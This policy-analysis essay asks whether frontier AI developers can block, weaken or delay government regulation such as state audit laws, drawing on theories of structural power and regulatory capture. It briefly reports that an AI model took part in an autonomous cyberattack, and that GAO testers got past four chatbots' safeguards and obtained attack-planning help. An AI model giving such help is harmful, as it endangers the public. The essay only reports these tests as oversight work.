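# Can frontier AI companies obstruct government policy? Evidence on their technical and financial leverage

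## What counts as obstruction, and where a policy can be stopped

A few frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks by themselves. Governments use these models in daily work, and investment in AI now matters to national economies. Can the companies therefore stop a government from carrying out a policy they dislike, and if so, under what conditions?

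The dependence is recent. In August 2026 OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models to US government users through a version of ChatGPT with federal security authorisation. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, noted that this came weeks after one of the advanced models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack. Federal agencies have also relied heavily on trial periods and discounts, according to Sterling Thomas, chief scientist at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, as reported in ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's latest valuation at $965 billion in June. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that three American companies might list their shares that year at more than $1 trillion, which no company had ever done on a US exchange.

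The legal scholar Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect* that a few private firms now decide what frontier models to build, how quickly and with what safeguards, and that much of the economy has come to depend on their success. Chesterman also insists that states keep formidable powers. US export controls on advanced chips, for instance, have shown that Washington can limit access to the computing power frontier models require. Governments and AI firms depend on each other, so dependence alone does not show which side would give way in a dispute.

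Obstruction is any action by a firm, or a government's fear of the firm's reaction, that blocks, weakens, delays or nullifies a policy the government would otherwise have carried out. This includes cases where the firm does nothing and officials hold back because they need what it provides, a form of influence that political scientists call structural power. The definition applies whether or not the policy was wise.

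### The developers and their suppliers

Under one definition, from a 2026 Illinois statute, a frontier developer is a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The statute puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. That probably covers only a handful of companies today, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

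AI developers depend on the companies that make chips and rent out computing power. Anthropic told prospective investors that it relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure and on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for advanced chips, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Wall Street Journal figures that put the company's cloud commitments, most of which it cannot cancel, at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, including $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon.

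The two groups overlap. Google builds frontier models and rents computing power to a rival. SpaceX owns xAI and, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, supplies computing capacity to Anthropic. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia hold stakes in Anthropic, but a stake need not bring control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, that carries almost no voting rights.

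The distinction matters because the companies can withhold different things. Anthropic can refuse to supply its Claude models, but it cannot cancel a data centre that Amazon plans to build. A governor who fears losing that data centre is worried about Amazon's reaction, and Amazon may not care much about a rule on model audits. It might care if the rule cut Anthropic's sales. Anthropic's income varies with use while many of its costs are fixed, so lower sales could leave it struggling to pay suppliers such as Amazon, which would then have their own reason to oppose the rule.

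### Leverage and lobbying

Suppose a ministry handles its case files with one company's model. The company then has technical leverage, because it can cut off access, and the damage would depend on how long the ministry needs to bring in another supplier. Technical leverage can also come from knowledge, since a regulator that cannot understand a model without its maker's help depends on that maker. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists this information gap among the conditions that make regulatory capture, the steering of regulation towards the industry's interest, more likely in AI. Substitutes reduce technical leverage. Thomas of the GAO pointed agencies to open-weight models, which an organisation can run on its own machines. Foreign developers build many of these models, which restricts federal use, but US companies have begun to release more.

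Financial leverage comes from the investment, tax revenue, jobs or market value that a government fears losing. A firm can have a lot of it even if it has no government customers.

Lobbying, campaign donations and the hiring of former officials are forms of instrumental power that any rich industry can use. Observers can easily mistake their effects for the effects of dependence. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the company's campaign would have worked just as well if the government could immediately replace the company's model and would lose no investment by opposing it. If so, the company won by lobbying, and the case provides little evidence about leverage peculiar to AI.

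### An audit rule from proposal to penalty

Suppose a state government wants to require every company that trains very large models to hire an independent auditor once a year. The auditor would check whether the company follows its own published safety procedures and report to the state, which could fine the company for not following them. California and Illinois have debated versions of this requirement.

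Officials have to put a rule on the agenda before anyone drafts it, and at this stage a firm can try to change how they see the problem. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes companies linking lighter regulation to geopolitical rivalry and presenting themselves as essential to national security. Anthropic urged the US government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, and both Anthropic and OpenAI proposed that federal agencies develop their own ability to assess powerful systems. Officials persuaded by such proposals might settle for a voluntary testing partnership and never ask for compulsory audits.

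Drafting determines which companies the rule covers and what the auditor may see. Lobbying at this stage is routine. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected when the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency of the US government, revised a contract clause on AI. In 2025, California legislators working on SB 53, a bill on safety at large AI developers, raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and deleted a clause that would have required independent audits from 2030, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Meanwhile, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety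 agreement with a US federal agency. A similar provision in the imaginary rule could keep the audit duty but exempt most of the companies it was meant to cover.

Before a vote, a firm can lobby legislators, fund campaigns, or make an exit threat, a warning that it will leave the state or withhold a product there. If the bill passes, the firm can press the governor to veto it. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that included audits, in September 2024. The law firm Goodwin (2025) attributes the veto to concern that the bill would hold back innovation by the state's leading AI companies, while Transformer says Newsom gave in to industry pressure. Both may be right, since a governor can worry about an industry's health and also yield to its lobbyists.

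After a rule passes, a firm can still obstruct it by repeatedly delaying its start date, even without defeating it. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the first US state law to require annual independent audits, but the audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, almost eighteen months later. During such an interval, a firm can seek an amendment, go to court, or press Congress for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

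Audits also require someone to write technical standards, because auditors need to know what to measure. The main US framework for managing AI risk, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary. TechNet, a trade group, objected that the Illinois law would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The objection serves TechNet's members, but it has merit. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. A firm can exploit this difficulty by arguing over methods for years, or by proposing a standard that its existing paperwork already meets. In Illinois, the developer even writes part of the standard,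 since auditors check compliance with the company's own safety framework.

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that auditors need to see a developer's internal systems. A firm could delay that access, or narrow it by citing trade secrets. Who pays the auditor also matters. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, found that cloud companies pay the "independent" assessors who verify their security claims for the US government. The Illinois law does set standards against financial conflicts of interest.

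Governments can inspect some things without a company's cooperation. In spring 2026, GAO investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and got past the safeguards of all four. In less than 12 hours of testing, each provided information useful for planning an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Such tests can expose a weak safeguard, but they cannot establish whether a company carried out the internal reviews it promised.

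The last stage is the penalty. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, by thezvi's account, and at that rate the company takes in $3 million about every 24 minutes. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A company facing a small fine may pay it and carry on, although a public finding against it could still drive away customers or help plaintiffs in a lawsuit. In Illinois only the attorney general can bring a civil enforcement case, so the rule would go unenforced if that office were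 unwilling to act.

### Possible outcomes

| Outcome | Meaning | Example from the audit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | The policy never takes legal effect | The governor vetoes the bill |
| Weakened | The policy takes effect with less force or reach than the government intended | Legislators delete the audits and keep the reporting duties |
| Delayed | The policy takes effect later than the government intended | Legislators move the first audit from 2028 to 2030 |
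| Unenforced | The duty exists in law, but nobody applies it | Auditors never get proper access, and the state brings no case |
| Carried out as planned | The policy does what the government set out to do | Auditors report every year, and the state acts on violations |

A single policy can have several of these outcomes in turn, and how a change is classified depends on which earlier version it is compared with. The deleted audit clause in SB 53 came from amendments that, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, implemented a recommendation from the expert group Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee approved the amended bill 9–0 in July 2025, over objections from technology companies. The clause was gone by early September. Its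 deletion weakened the bill relative to the July text but restored the position on audits from before July.

### The problem of proof

Calling an outcome obstruction implies that a company helped cause it, but a delay may benefit a company that did nothing to bring it about. For example, a legislature might well postpone compulsory audits because it doubts that enough competent auditors exist, given that California created a registry for AI auditors and Virginia ordered work on a licensing scheme only in 2026. The legislature would then choose the same date whatever developers wanted.

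Influence is even harder to detect when officials drop a policy before proposing it. For example, an adviser might tell a governor that a developer could move its headquarters if the state required audits, and the governor might drop the idea. No draft, vote or letter would record the decision, and the developer might never learn of it. Researchers can look for indirect evidence by comparing similar places, one of which hosts the firms. California, home to leading developers, dropped an audit requirement in 2025, while Illinois adopted one a year later. Financial leverage would produce that pattern, but other factors could also explain it. Anthropic supported the Illinois bill and sent representatives to the signing, and the bill's House sponsor could point to an attack on a water utility in which the attackers had used AI.

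Zeerak Talat of the University of Edinburgh, who worked on a study of corporate influence over AI policy, acknowledged a similar limit. Holyrood reported that the team could not show that companies' attempts at capture caused the disenfranchisement of citizens. An OpenAI executive has endorsed compulsory third-party reviews of AI systems, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, but Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals. Public support for regulation therefore doesn't settle whether a company has obstructed policy, and the useful evidence is what the company did about a particular proposal.

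Three questions therefore apply to every case:

1. What did the government want?
2. What could the firm withhold?
3. What happened, compared with the likely alternative?

For the audit clause in SB 53, even the first question has no clear answer. An Assembly committee wanted audits, but Governor Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, which contained them. On the second, Transformer describes private objections, Lehane's letter, newly hired lobbyists and new campaign committees, but no threat to withhold a model or an investment. The third is the hardest because, if the clause had stayed, California might have had audits from 2030, or Newsom might have vetoed the whole bill. If legislators cut the clause to avoid a veto, the explanation depends on what Newsom feared, and the record of SB 53 contains very little about that. The evidence supports "weakened" and makes industry influence plausible,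 but it does not demonstrate technical or financial leverage.

Obstruction can also be lawful. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its models to be used for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated in violation of the First Amendment, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Refusing to sell or going to court is not in itself an abuse, even when it stops a policy. Lying to the state is an abuse, and from January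 2027 Illinois law prohibits developers from materially misrepresenting catastrophic risk or their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

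## Theories of business power: why governments yield to firms they depend on

Political scientists explain why governments yield to companies in terms of instrumental power, such as lobbying and donations, or structural power, which comes from a government's dependence on a company.

*Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson, 2002) describes how interest in structural power grew out of dissatisfaction with the study of lobbying. From the late 1960s, many scholars argued that business ran politics through its money and its friends in government. Critics replied that business people controlled too few high offices for this to be true, that rival groups had votes, and that companies often disagreed with one another. By the mid-1970s, few scholars still believed in a united business elite, and some began to attribute business power to the economy itself.

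### The fear of falling investment

The political scientist Charles Lindblom made the best-known version of the structural argument in *Politics and Markets* (1977) and returned to it in "The Market as Prison" (1982). In a market economy, private firms decide where, when and how much to invest, and they invest only where they expect a profit. He argued that if a new policy lowers expected profits, investment falls, jobs disappear and voters blame the politicians in charge. Politicians anticipate this, so they drop the policy or never propose it. Lindblom called the mechanism an "automatic punishing recoil". Nobody has to organise it, because it results from thousands of separate business decisions.

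The sociologist Fred Block reached a similar conclusion from the Marxist side in his 1977 essay *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, which Jacobin reprinted in 2020. Block argued that governments tend to protect the interests of capital, even when business owners have no common political plan, because the people who run the state need a healthy economy whatever their ideology. A slump cuts tax revenue, makes borrowing harder and erodes their public support. So they watch what Block calls business confidence, the sum of every firm's judgement about whether a country is stable, whether taxes will rise and whether officials will interfere. When confidence falls, so does investment. In Block's account, this gives investors a veto over policy, and lobbying only adds to their influence.

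Block illustrates the veto with a scenario, based partly on Salvador Allende's Chile, in which a reforming left-wing government wins an election. Speculators immediately start selling the currency. Prices rise, and the government responds with controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange. These controls frighten domestic owners, who stop investing. Unemployment and shortages follow, and the government either abandons its programme or falls. In Block's account, this can happen without owners conspiring against the government, though some may.

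The veto is weaker during major wars and depressions. In a major war, the state controls capital flows and military production keeps the economy going. In a depression, investment has already collapsed, so the threat of losing it has little force. Block uses this to explain how Franklin Roosevelt could appoint a Treasury secretary from outside the financial industry in the 1930s and take the United States off the gold standard. Owners of capital disliked these policies but had no safer country to move to. Once a recovery begins, business regains its veto. By the same reasoning, a government in the middle of an AI investment boom has more to fear from developers and their suppliers than one whose boom has ended.

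The argument's obvious weakness is that governments often do things business hates. Hacker and Pierson report the critics' joke that if the market is a prison, it must have a large exercise yard. Countries with market economies have very different taxes, labour laws and welfare systems, and a theory in which governments always yield to business can't explain these differences.

Lindblom and Block's argument also fits frontier AI imperfectly. They wrote about the combined effect of many investors, whereas only a few companies train frontier models. Because their argument concerns lost investment, it covers financial but not technical leverage.

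### Taxes that leave investment unchanged

In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) tested the logic of the argument with a formal model. They concluded that it is false in a static sense. Once a government has the right taxes and transfers in place, private investment can continue under almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners.

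Suppose, for example, that the state taxes only uninvested profits, at 30%, so a firm can deduct whatever it invests. The firm can invest 100 this year to get back 110 next year. The deduction saves it 30 in tax, so the investment costs it 70. Next year it pays 33 in tax on the 110 and keeps 77. Its return is 10%, the same as it would have earned with no tax, so it has no reason to invest less. The state still collects 30% of the profits that the owners take out.

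The result changes if investors expect the tax to rise. Suppose the rate is 30% this year but the government has promised to raise it to 50% next year. The investment still costs the firm 70, but the firm now keeps only 55 of the 110. The same project would return 10% under a permanent tax of either 30% or 50%, but it loses money if the firm starts it just before the increase, so a sensible firm waits. Przeworski and Wallerstein identify this problem in their dynamic analysis. A policy that would not reduce investment once in force can still reduce it while firms are anticipating the change.

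Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995) later applied the same reasoning to capital that can cross borders. In *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, they found that mobility tightens the limits on taxing capital only when investors expect taxes to rise. If taxes are stable and well designed, a government can collect substantial revenue from uninvested profits whether or not capital is mobile. They therefore doubted that mobility explained the fall in tax rates over the previous fifteen years.

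These results concern a profits tax, so they do not carry over directly to safety rules. An annual audit costs roughly the same whether or not a developer builds one more data centre, so it should have little effect on that decision. But a rule that delays a model's release for months could reduce the return on every investment behind it. The point about anticipation applies more widely. The government may be most exposed between announcing a rule and enforcing it, when companies know a rule is coming but not how strict it will be. Illinois is now in this period, until its audit requirement takes effect.

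### Mobility and the level of government

Przeworski and Wallerstein showed that a government can depend on firms without having to yield to them. Later researchers tried to work out when it does have to yield. Hacker and Pierson argue that structural power varies with whether policymakers believe the threat of lost investment. They are more likely to believe it if the firm can easily move, as a company that rents its offices can and a mine cannot. The policy also has to threaten profits, and even then some firms may lose while others gain, so officials get a mixed signal.

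Mobility depends partly on which government makes the rule, because a firm can move between US states much more easily than between countries. Hacker and Pierson tested this idea on the history of American social policy. Before the Great Depression, states made most social policy, and their officials constantly worried that reform would drive employers elsewhere. They mostly passed laws that employers wanted or would accept. Compensation for workplace accidents spread quickly after 1910, when a National Association of Manufacturers survey found 95% support among employers, who were tired of unpredictable lawsuits. By contrast, only six states had passed old-age pension laws by 1929, each of which let counties opt out, and roughly 1,000 people nationwide received a pension.

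The Depression moved social policy to the federal government. Employers could no longer play one state off against another and had to rely on lobbying while the public was hostile to them. Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935. Employers later softened parts of it, but its basic structure survived.

This evidence is persuasive but indirect. Hacker and Pierson admit that it is hard to prove a threat influenced policy when nobody had to make it, so they look for the pattern such a threat would leave. Courts and divided legislatures also blocked state reforms in this period, but they explain less well why the laws that employers accepted got through and the ones they feared did not.

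If exit threats work best against states, AI developers should prefer state regulation to federal regulation, and a developer that asks Congress to override state laws is giving up some of its structural power. It might do so because it expects Congress to pass a weaker rule, or none. It might also doubt that moving would free it from the state rule. If a California rule applies to every company that sells a model there, a developer that moves its head office to Texas still has to comply or give up its Californian customers.

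Hacker and Pierson also warn that a company that expects to lose may support a mild bill to avoid a harsh one. A researcher who sees only the final vote could mistake this concession for a victory. Anthropic's support for the Illinois audit law could reflect a real preference for audits, a calculation about what might otherwise pass, or both. Their second warning is that companies adapt to laws they once opposed and may come to like them, so their attitude years later is poor evidence of who originally wanted the law.

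### Silent fear and open refusal

For Hacker and Pierson, structural power mainly keeps options off the agenda, while lobbying shapes the details of a bill. Culpepper and Reinke, in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, think this view underrates structural power, because a company can also use its economic position deliberately by refusing a government's terms. They compare business to a poker player whose structural power is her hand and whose instrumental power is everything else that helps her win, such as a good poker face or opponents who hope she will give them a job. The other players sometimes fold before she does anything, but at other times she has to show her hand.

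They therefore separate the source of a company's power from the way the power works:

| Source of power | Automatic: the firm does nothing | Strategic: the firm acts deliberately |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Officials drop a rule because they fear losing investment | The firm rejects the government's terms because it can earn enough elsewhere |
| Instrumental | Officials share the industry's outlook or hope to work in it later | The firm lobbies or funds campaigns |

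A company's strength in a direct confrontation depends on its outside option, meaning what it would earn if it refused the government's deal. Culpepper and Reinke draw their evidence from the bank rescues of 2008, when a British bank that earned most of its revenue abroad could defy its government, but large American banks could not because they depended on the US market. A company can do this without leaving the country if it earns enough elsewhere that it has little reason to fear the regulator's future penalties.

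Governments have power over companies too, because officials who control access to a profitable market can make a company's refusal to comply expensive for years afterwards. A company's size alone therefore doesn't show how easily it can resist a particular government. A developer that earns most of its revenue in the United States is in a weak position to defy Washington, but might easily defy a small country that accounts for 1% of its sales.

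Some scholars prefer the older, narrower meaning of structural power. Kalaitzake (2022), in *Structural Power without Structure*, defines it as the capacity of business to exert indirect influence over policy. An open refusal in negotiations is direct, so it falls outside this definition. The disagreement is partly about words, but the distinction between automatic and strategic power is useful for AI because an open refusal usually leaves a record, while a government's unspoken fear may not.

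### Belief, public attention and protest

Governments act on what they believe about a company, and they can be wrong. Tasha Fairfield, who studied attempts to tax the rich in Argentina, Bolivia and Chile, argues in *Structural Power in Latin America* (2016) that a reform activates structural power only if policymakers expect it to hurt investment. Even expert economists may disagree about whether it will. A government can go ahead if it thinks investors are bluffing, or may give up a harmless policy because it wrongly believes them.

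Lobbying can change these beliefs. Companies regularly claim that a new tax will destroy investment. Officials often dismiss this as self-serving, but Fairfield finds that they take it more seriously from businesses with technical expertise, access to the media or close relationships with officials. This makes lobbying hard to separate from dependence. A lobbyist who convinces a governor that a company will build its data centre elsewhere is using instrumental power to create structural power. The risk of this may be greater in AI than in taxation, because developers know far more than most officials about what a rule would cost them.

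Capital mobility matters less than one might expect in the cases Fairfield examines in *Private Wealth and Public Revenue in Latin America*. Argentina raised its corporate tax rate from 20% to 35% after 1991 even though capital could move freely. Chile's rate was still only 17% in 2009. One reason for the difference is that Chile's business elite was united and had close ties to right-wing parties, while Argentina's was fragmented. Even a group that cannot leave can win if it is able to organise. Argentine farmers could hardly take their land abroad, but their sustained protest forced the government to revoke an increase in export taxes in 2008.

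Public attention may weaken business power. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argued that companies do best on issues that voters ignore, where they can use their expertise in private discussions with regulators. When voters start paying attention, politicians have a reason to follow public opinion instead. AI rules involve many issues that draw little public attention, including the technical standards for audits and the definition of a covered model.

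Fairfield's evidence suggests that media attention is not enough to overcome business influence. Several Latin American tax proposals received intense coverage, but the outcomes reflected the interests of the rich much more closely than those of the average voter. For example, a copper royalty proposed in Chile in 2004 failed. Organised protest had a stronger effect. Business owners in Chile's top 1% received more than 22% of national income but paid an average effective tax rate of about 15%, and for years governments hardly tried to change this. Mass student protests in 2011 and 2012 put the issue on the agenda, and President Michelle Bachelet proposed a major reform in 2014. But the protesters did not mobilise for the bill during negotiations, and business won important concessions by warning of lower investment and higher unemployment.

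In *Structural power in comparative political economy*, Fairfield (2015) concludes that either kind of power can be enough to shape policy, but a business group's influence is more extensive and consistent when it has both.

### Users as allies

Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed*, argue that large technology platforms and the public are often on the same side, whereas most of this research assumes that business and the public are opposed. People use Google, Amazon or Uber every day and value the convenience. A politician who threatens a service like these risks angering its users, even if the company employs few people locally and has no plans to cut investment. Culpepper and Thelen call this platform power. Like Lindblom's mechanism, it can work through anticipation alone, but the politician fears angry voters rather than a recession.

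Platforms can also openly recruit their users to oppose a policy. Most large companies would rather meet quietly with a regulator than have the issue debated in parliament, but a popular platform may want the public involved. Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California* notes that Google used its own services to campaign against an Australian law that would make it pay for news.

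Culpepper and Thelen argue that people support platforms while they think of themselves as consumers, but that this alliance can break when an event makes them think as citizens or reveals a conflict of interest with the company. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that US intelligence agencies were collecting data through the big platforms. The European Parliament was then working on the General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that had attracted heavy lobbying but little public interest. Coverage of the law increased sharply after the revelations, and public anger helped to strengthen it. Facebook faced a similar reaction in 2018, when the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. In one poll, 56% of American adults named Facebook as the technology company they trusted least, with Google next at 5%. California passed a sweeping privacy law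 soon afterwards.

AI developers with popular chatbots have the same direct connection to their users, but it is less clear that those users would fight for them. Someone who loses access to one chatbot can often open another within minutes, so a rule that affects a single developer may cause little inconvenience. A rule that made every chatbot slower or more restrictive would be a better test of users' support. Developers that sell mainly to businesses and government departments have fewer ordinary users to mobilise, but their customers may find it much harder to switch.

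### An illustrative bargaining example

The theories above suggest that whether a government yields to a firm depends on how much the firm's departure would hurt, how long the harm would last, and whether the firm would actually leave. Some invented numbers show how these factors interact.

Suppose a government wants to introduce a safety rule worth 10 a month to the public, in millions of dollars, for 24 months. The total value is 240. A developer says that it will withdraw its model if the rule takes effect. Its absence would cost the country 30 a month until another supplier replaced it. The government compares the value of the rule with the loss from exit, which depends on replacement time:

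| Replacement time | Loss from exit | Value of the rule | Government's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 180 | 240 | Holds firm |
| 8 months | 240 | 240 | Break-even |
| 12 months | 360 | 240 | Yields |

The break-even point is the total value of the rule divided by the monthly cost of exit, or 240 ÷ 30 = 8 months. The developer and the rule are the same in every row, and only the government's ability to replace the developer changes.

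A developer's threat to leave a country is credible only if compliance would cost more than the profit it would lose by leaving. Suppose a rule would cost the developer 5 a month, and its profit in the country before that cost is 20 a month. It would still make 15 a month if it complied and nothing if it left, so a government that knows these figures should ignore the threat, even if replacing the developer would take 12 months.

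The example rests on several assumptions:

- Exit is certain if the government believes the threat. If it is merely possible, the government should multiply the loss by the probability. With a replacement time of 12 months, it should yield only if it thinks the chance of exit is above two-thirds, since two-thirds of 360 is 240.
- The rule keeps its full value after the developer leaves, for example because it also protects people from other companies' models. If it were worth nothing until a replacement arrived, the break-even point would fall from 8 months to 6.
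- The monthly loss stays at 30 and then stops. In practice, some users would switch in a day and others might take years.
- Both sides know all the figures. A government usually has to estimate the developer's profit and compliance costs, often from information that the developer supplies.
- The dispute happens once, in one country, and neither side cares about its reputation.

The last assumption matters a great deal. If the developer expects four other governments to copy the rule, at a cost of 5 a month each, giving in would eventually cost it 25 a month. Giving up a profit of 20 in one country could then be worthwhile if it discouraged the others from copying the rule. The government must also consider its reputation, because a developer that wins with one threat has good reason to make another.

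In the same example, suppose the government pays in advance for a second supplier, which cuts its replacement time from 12 months to 6. It can now hold firm where it would otherwise have yielded. It gains 240 if the developer stays, or 60 if the developer leaves, because the country then loses 180. The preparation is therefore worth between 60 and 240, and it has value even if the government never uses the second supplier.

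A government can replace a developer faster if a rival is ready to take over its contracts. If every developer refuses the same rule, though, the government may have no alternative supplier. Some governments can also coerce a developer legally. A fine or a ban on future government contracts makes refusal more expensive, and an emergency order might prevent the developer from withdrawing at all.

### Conditions to test

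If structural power explains obstruction in AI policy, governments should yield more often when replacement is slow and exit is believable, and less often when companies are divided or the state has strong means of coercion. These are the questions to ask of each case:

1. Replacement time: how long would the government or the economy have needed to substitute another supplier, and had officials prepared for this before the dispute?
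2. Credibility of exit: would leaving have cost the firm more than complying, and what did officials believe at the time?
3. Unity among firms: did the firm's rivals oppose the policy too, or did some support it or offer to fill the gap?
4. Public attention: did voters follow the dispute, did anyone organise them, and did the firm's users take its side?
5. Coercion: what could the government do to make refusal more expensive or impossible, and was it willing to do it?

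## Capture and political settlement theories applied to AI developers

Structural power helps explain why a government might never write a rule. Capture theory and political settlement theory also deal with what happens to the rules it does write. Capture theory explains how an industry can turn regulation to its own benefit, and political settlement theory explains why states enforce some laws but not others.

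### Concentrated gains and dispersed costs

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. The article became the standard reference for the idea of "regulatory capture", although it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

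Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households $2 a year and earns five companies $30 million each. The public loses $200 million and the companies gain $150 million, so the country is worse off. But no household will spend an afternoon fighting over $2, while each company could spend millions defending the rule and still profit. Elections do little to correct this, because voters choose a representative for many policies at once and know little about most of them. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries angers ten rich industries and gets little credit from voters. In Stigler's account, the industry gives a political party votes and resources, such as campaign contributions, and receives regulation in return.

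Cash from the government is often the least useful thing an industry can ask for, because new companies will enter the market to share it. Stigler therefore expected industries to seek limits on new competitors, burdens on substitute products, or fixed prices. By the time he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since its creation in 1938.

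Stigler's main statistical example was the weight limits that every US state had placed on trucks by the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but 14,000 pounds if it served one. Across 48 states, Stigler found higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances, and where roads were better. These factors explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fits his theory, but it doesn't show what the railroads did in each state.

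Applied to AI, Stigler's theory predicts that the largest developers will favour rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. *Law Proofing the Future* describes how a dominant company can obtain such rules by presenting its internal procedures as "best practices" and asking the government to require them of everyone. The record on audits fits this prediction poorly, because the revenue thresholds in Illinois and California spare smaller developers the heaviest duties.

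### Why capture is usually partial

Stigler's theory had trouble with rules that hurt producers. According to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, it could not explain, for instance, why governments made electric utilities charge customers 500 miles away the same rate as customers next door. In 1976, Sam Peltzman, also at the University of Chicago, addressed the problem with a model in which politicians want support from both producers and consumers.

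An invented market illustrates the result. A company can make a product for $20 a unit, and at a price of p dollars it sells 100 − p units. Its profit is highest at a price of $60, where it earns $1,600. If the regulator cuts the price to $59, the company loses only $1, while consumers gain about $40. A politician who cares even slightly about consumers will make that cut. Raising the price from $20 to $21, by contrast, gives the company $79 and costs consumers about the same. A politician who values the industry's support more than consumers' support will allow that increase. The regulated price therefore ends up between $20 and $60, depending on how much support each side can offer.

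Peltzman's model also predicts that legislators will give up the details of a safety rule that cost developers a lot and that voters barely notice, and keep the parts voters care about. Illinois roughly fits this prediction, since it passed an annual audit requirement but kept the fines small. But legislators could have set low fines for other reasons, such as a belief that bad publicity would be punishment enough.

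California's 2018 privacy law is a clearer compromise. *Law Proofing the Future* reports that a wealthy property developer was funding a ballot initiative with strong privacy protections, and that legislators rushed the law through to head off the initiative, partly using language from lobbyists and industry insiders. The industry preferred the law to the initiative, but the law still gave the public more privacy protection than it had before.

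Peltzman later noted that a rule can benefit the public and still favour large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples. Established firms can bear the high cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective far better than small ones can, and the banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business. So if an audit law gave big AI developers an advantage, that would not show that the law was useless or that the developers had written it.

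### Regulators who hide what they know

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models how capture could work inside an agency. The model has a company, an agency that regulates it, and a legislature that oversees the agency. The company knows whether its costs are high or low, but the legislature does not, so a company with low costs can claim they are high and collect a larger payment. The agency sometimes discovers the truth. It cannot invent evidence, but it can hide what it has found and claim that its search failed.

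This gives the company a reason to reward officials for staying silent. Bribes are rare, but officials may hope for a job in the industry, value friendships there, or want to avoid public criticism. Such favours cost the company more than they are worth to officials. Suppose silence is worth $12 million to the company, and it must spend $1.50 to give officials a benefit worth $1. The most it can offer them is then worth $12 million ÷ 1.5 = $8 million. The legislature can prevent the deal by making disclosure worth at least $8 million to the agency, or by reducing what the company gains from silence. In the model, it reduces that gain by offering the company weaker rewards for cutting costs, because strong rewards make the hidden information more valuable.

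Laffont and Tirole (1991) conclude that an interest group has more power when it benefits from keeping the legislature uninformed. AI developers are often in this position. An official who discovers that a developer skipped a safety test could report that the evidence was inconclusive, and few legislators would be able to check.

The legislature also can't easily tell a dishonest agency from an ignorant one, since both report that they found nothing. *Law Proofing the Future* reports that in April 2025 the GAO described a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise and said that government pay made them hard to recruit and keep. An agency with more experts would find more problems and have less excuse for reporting none.

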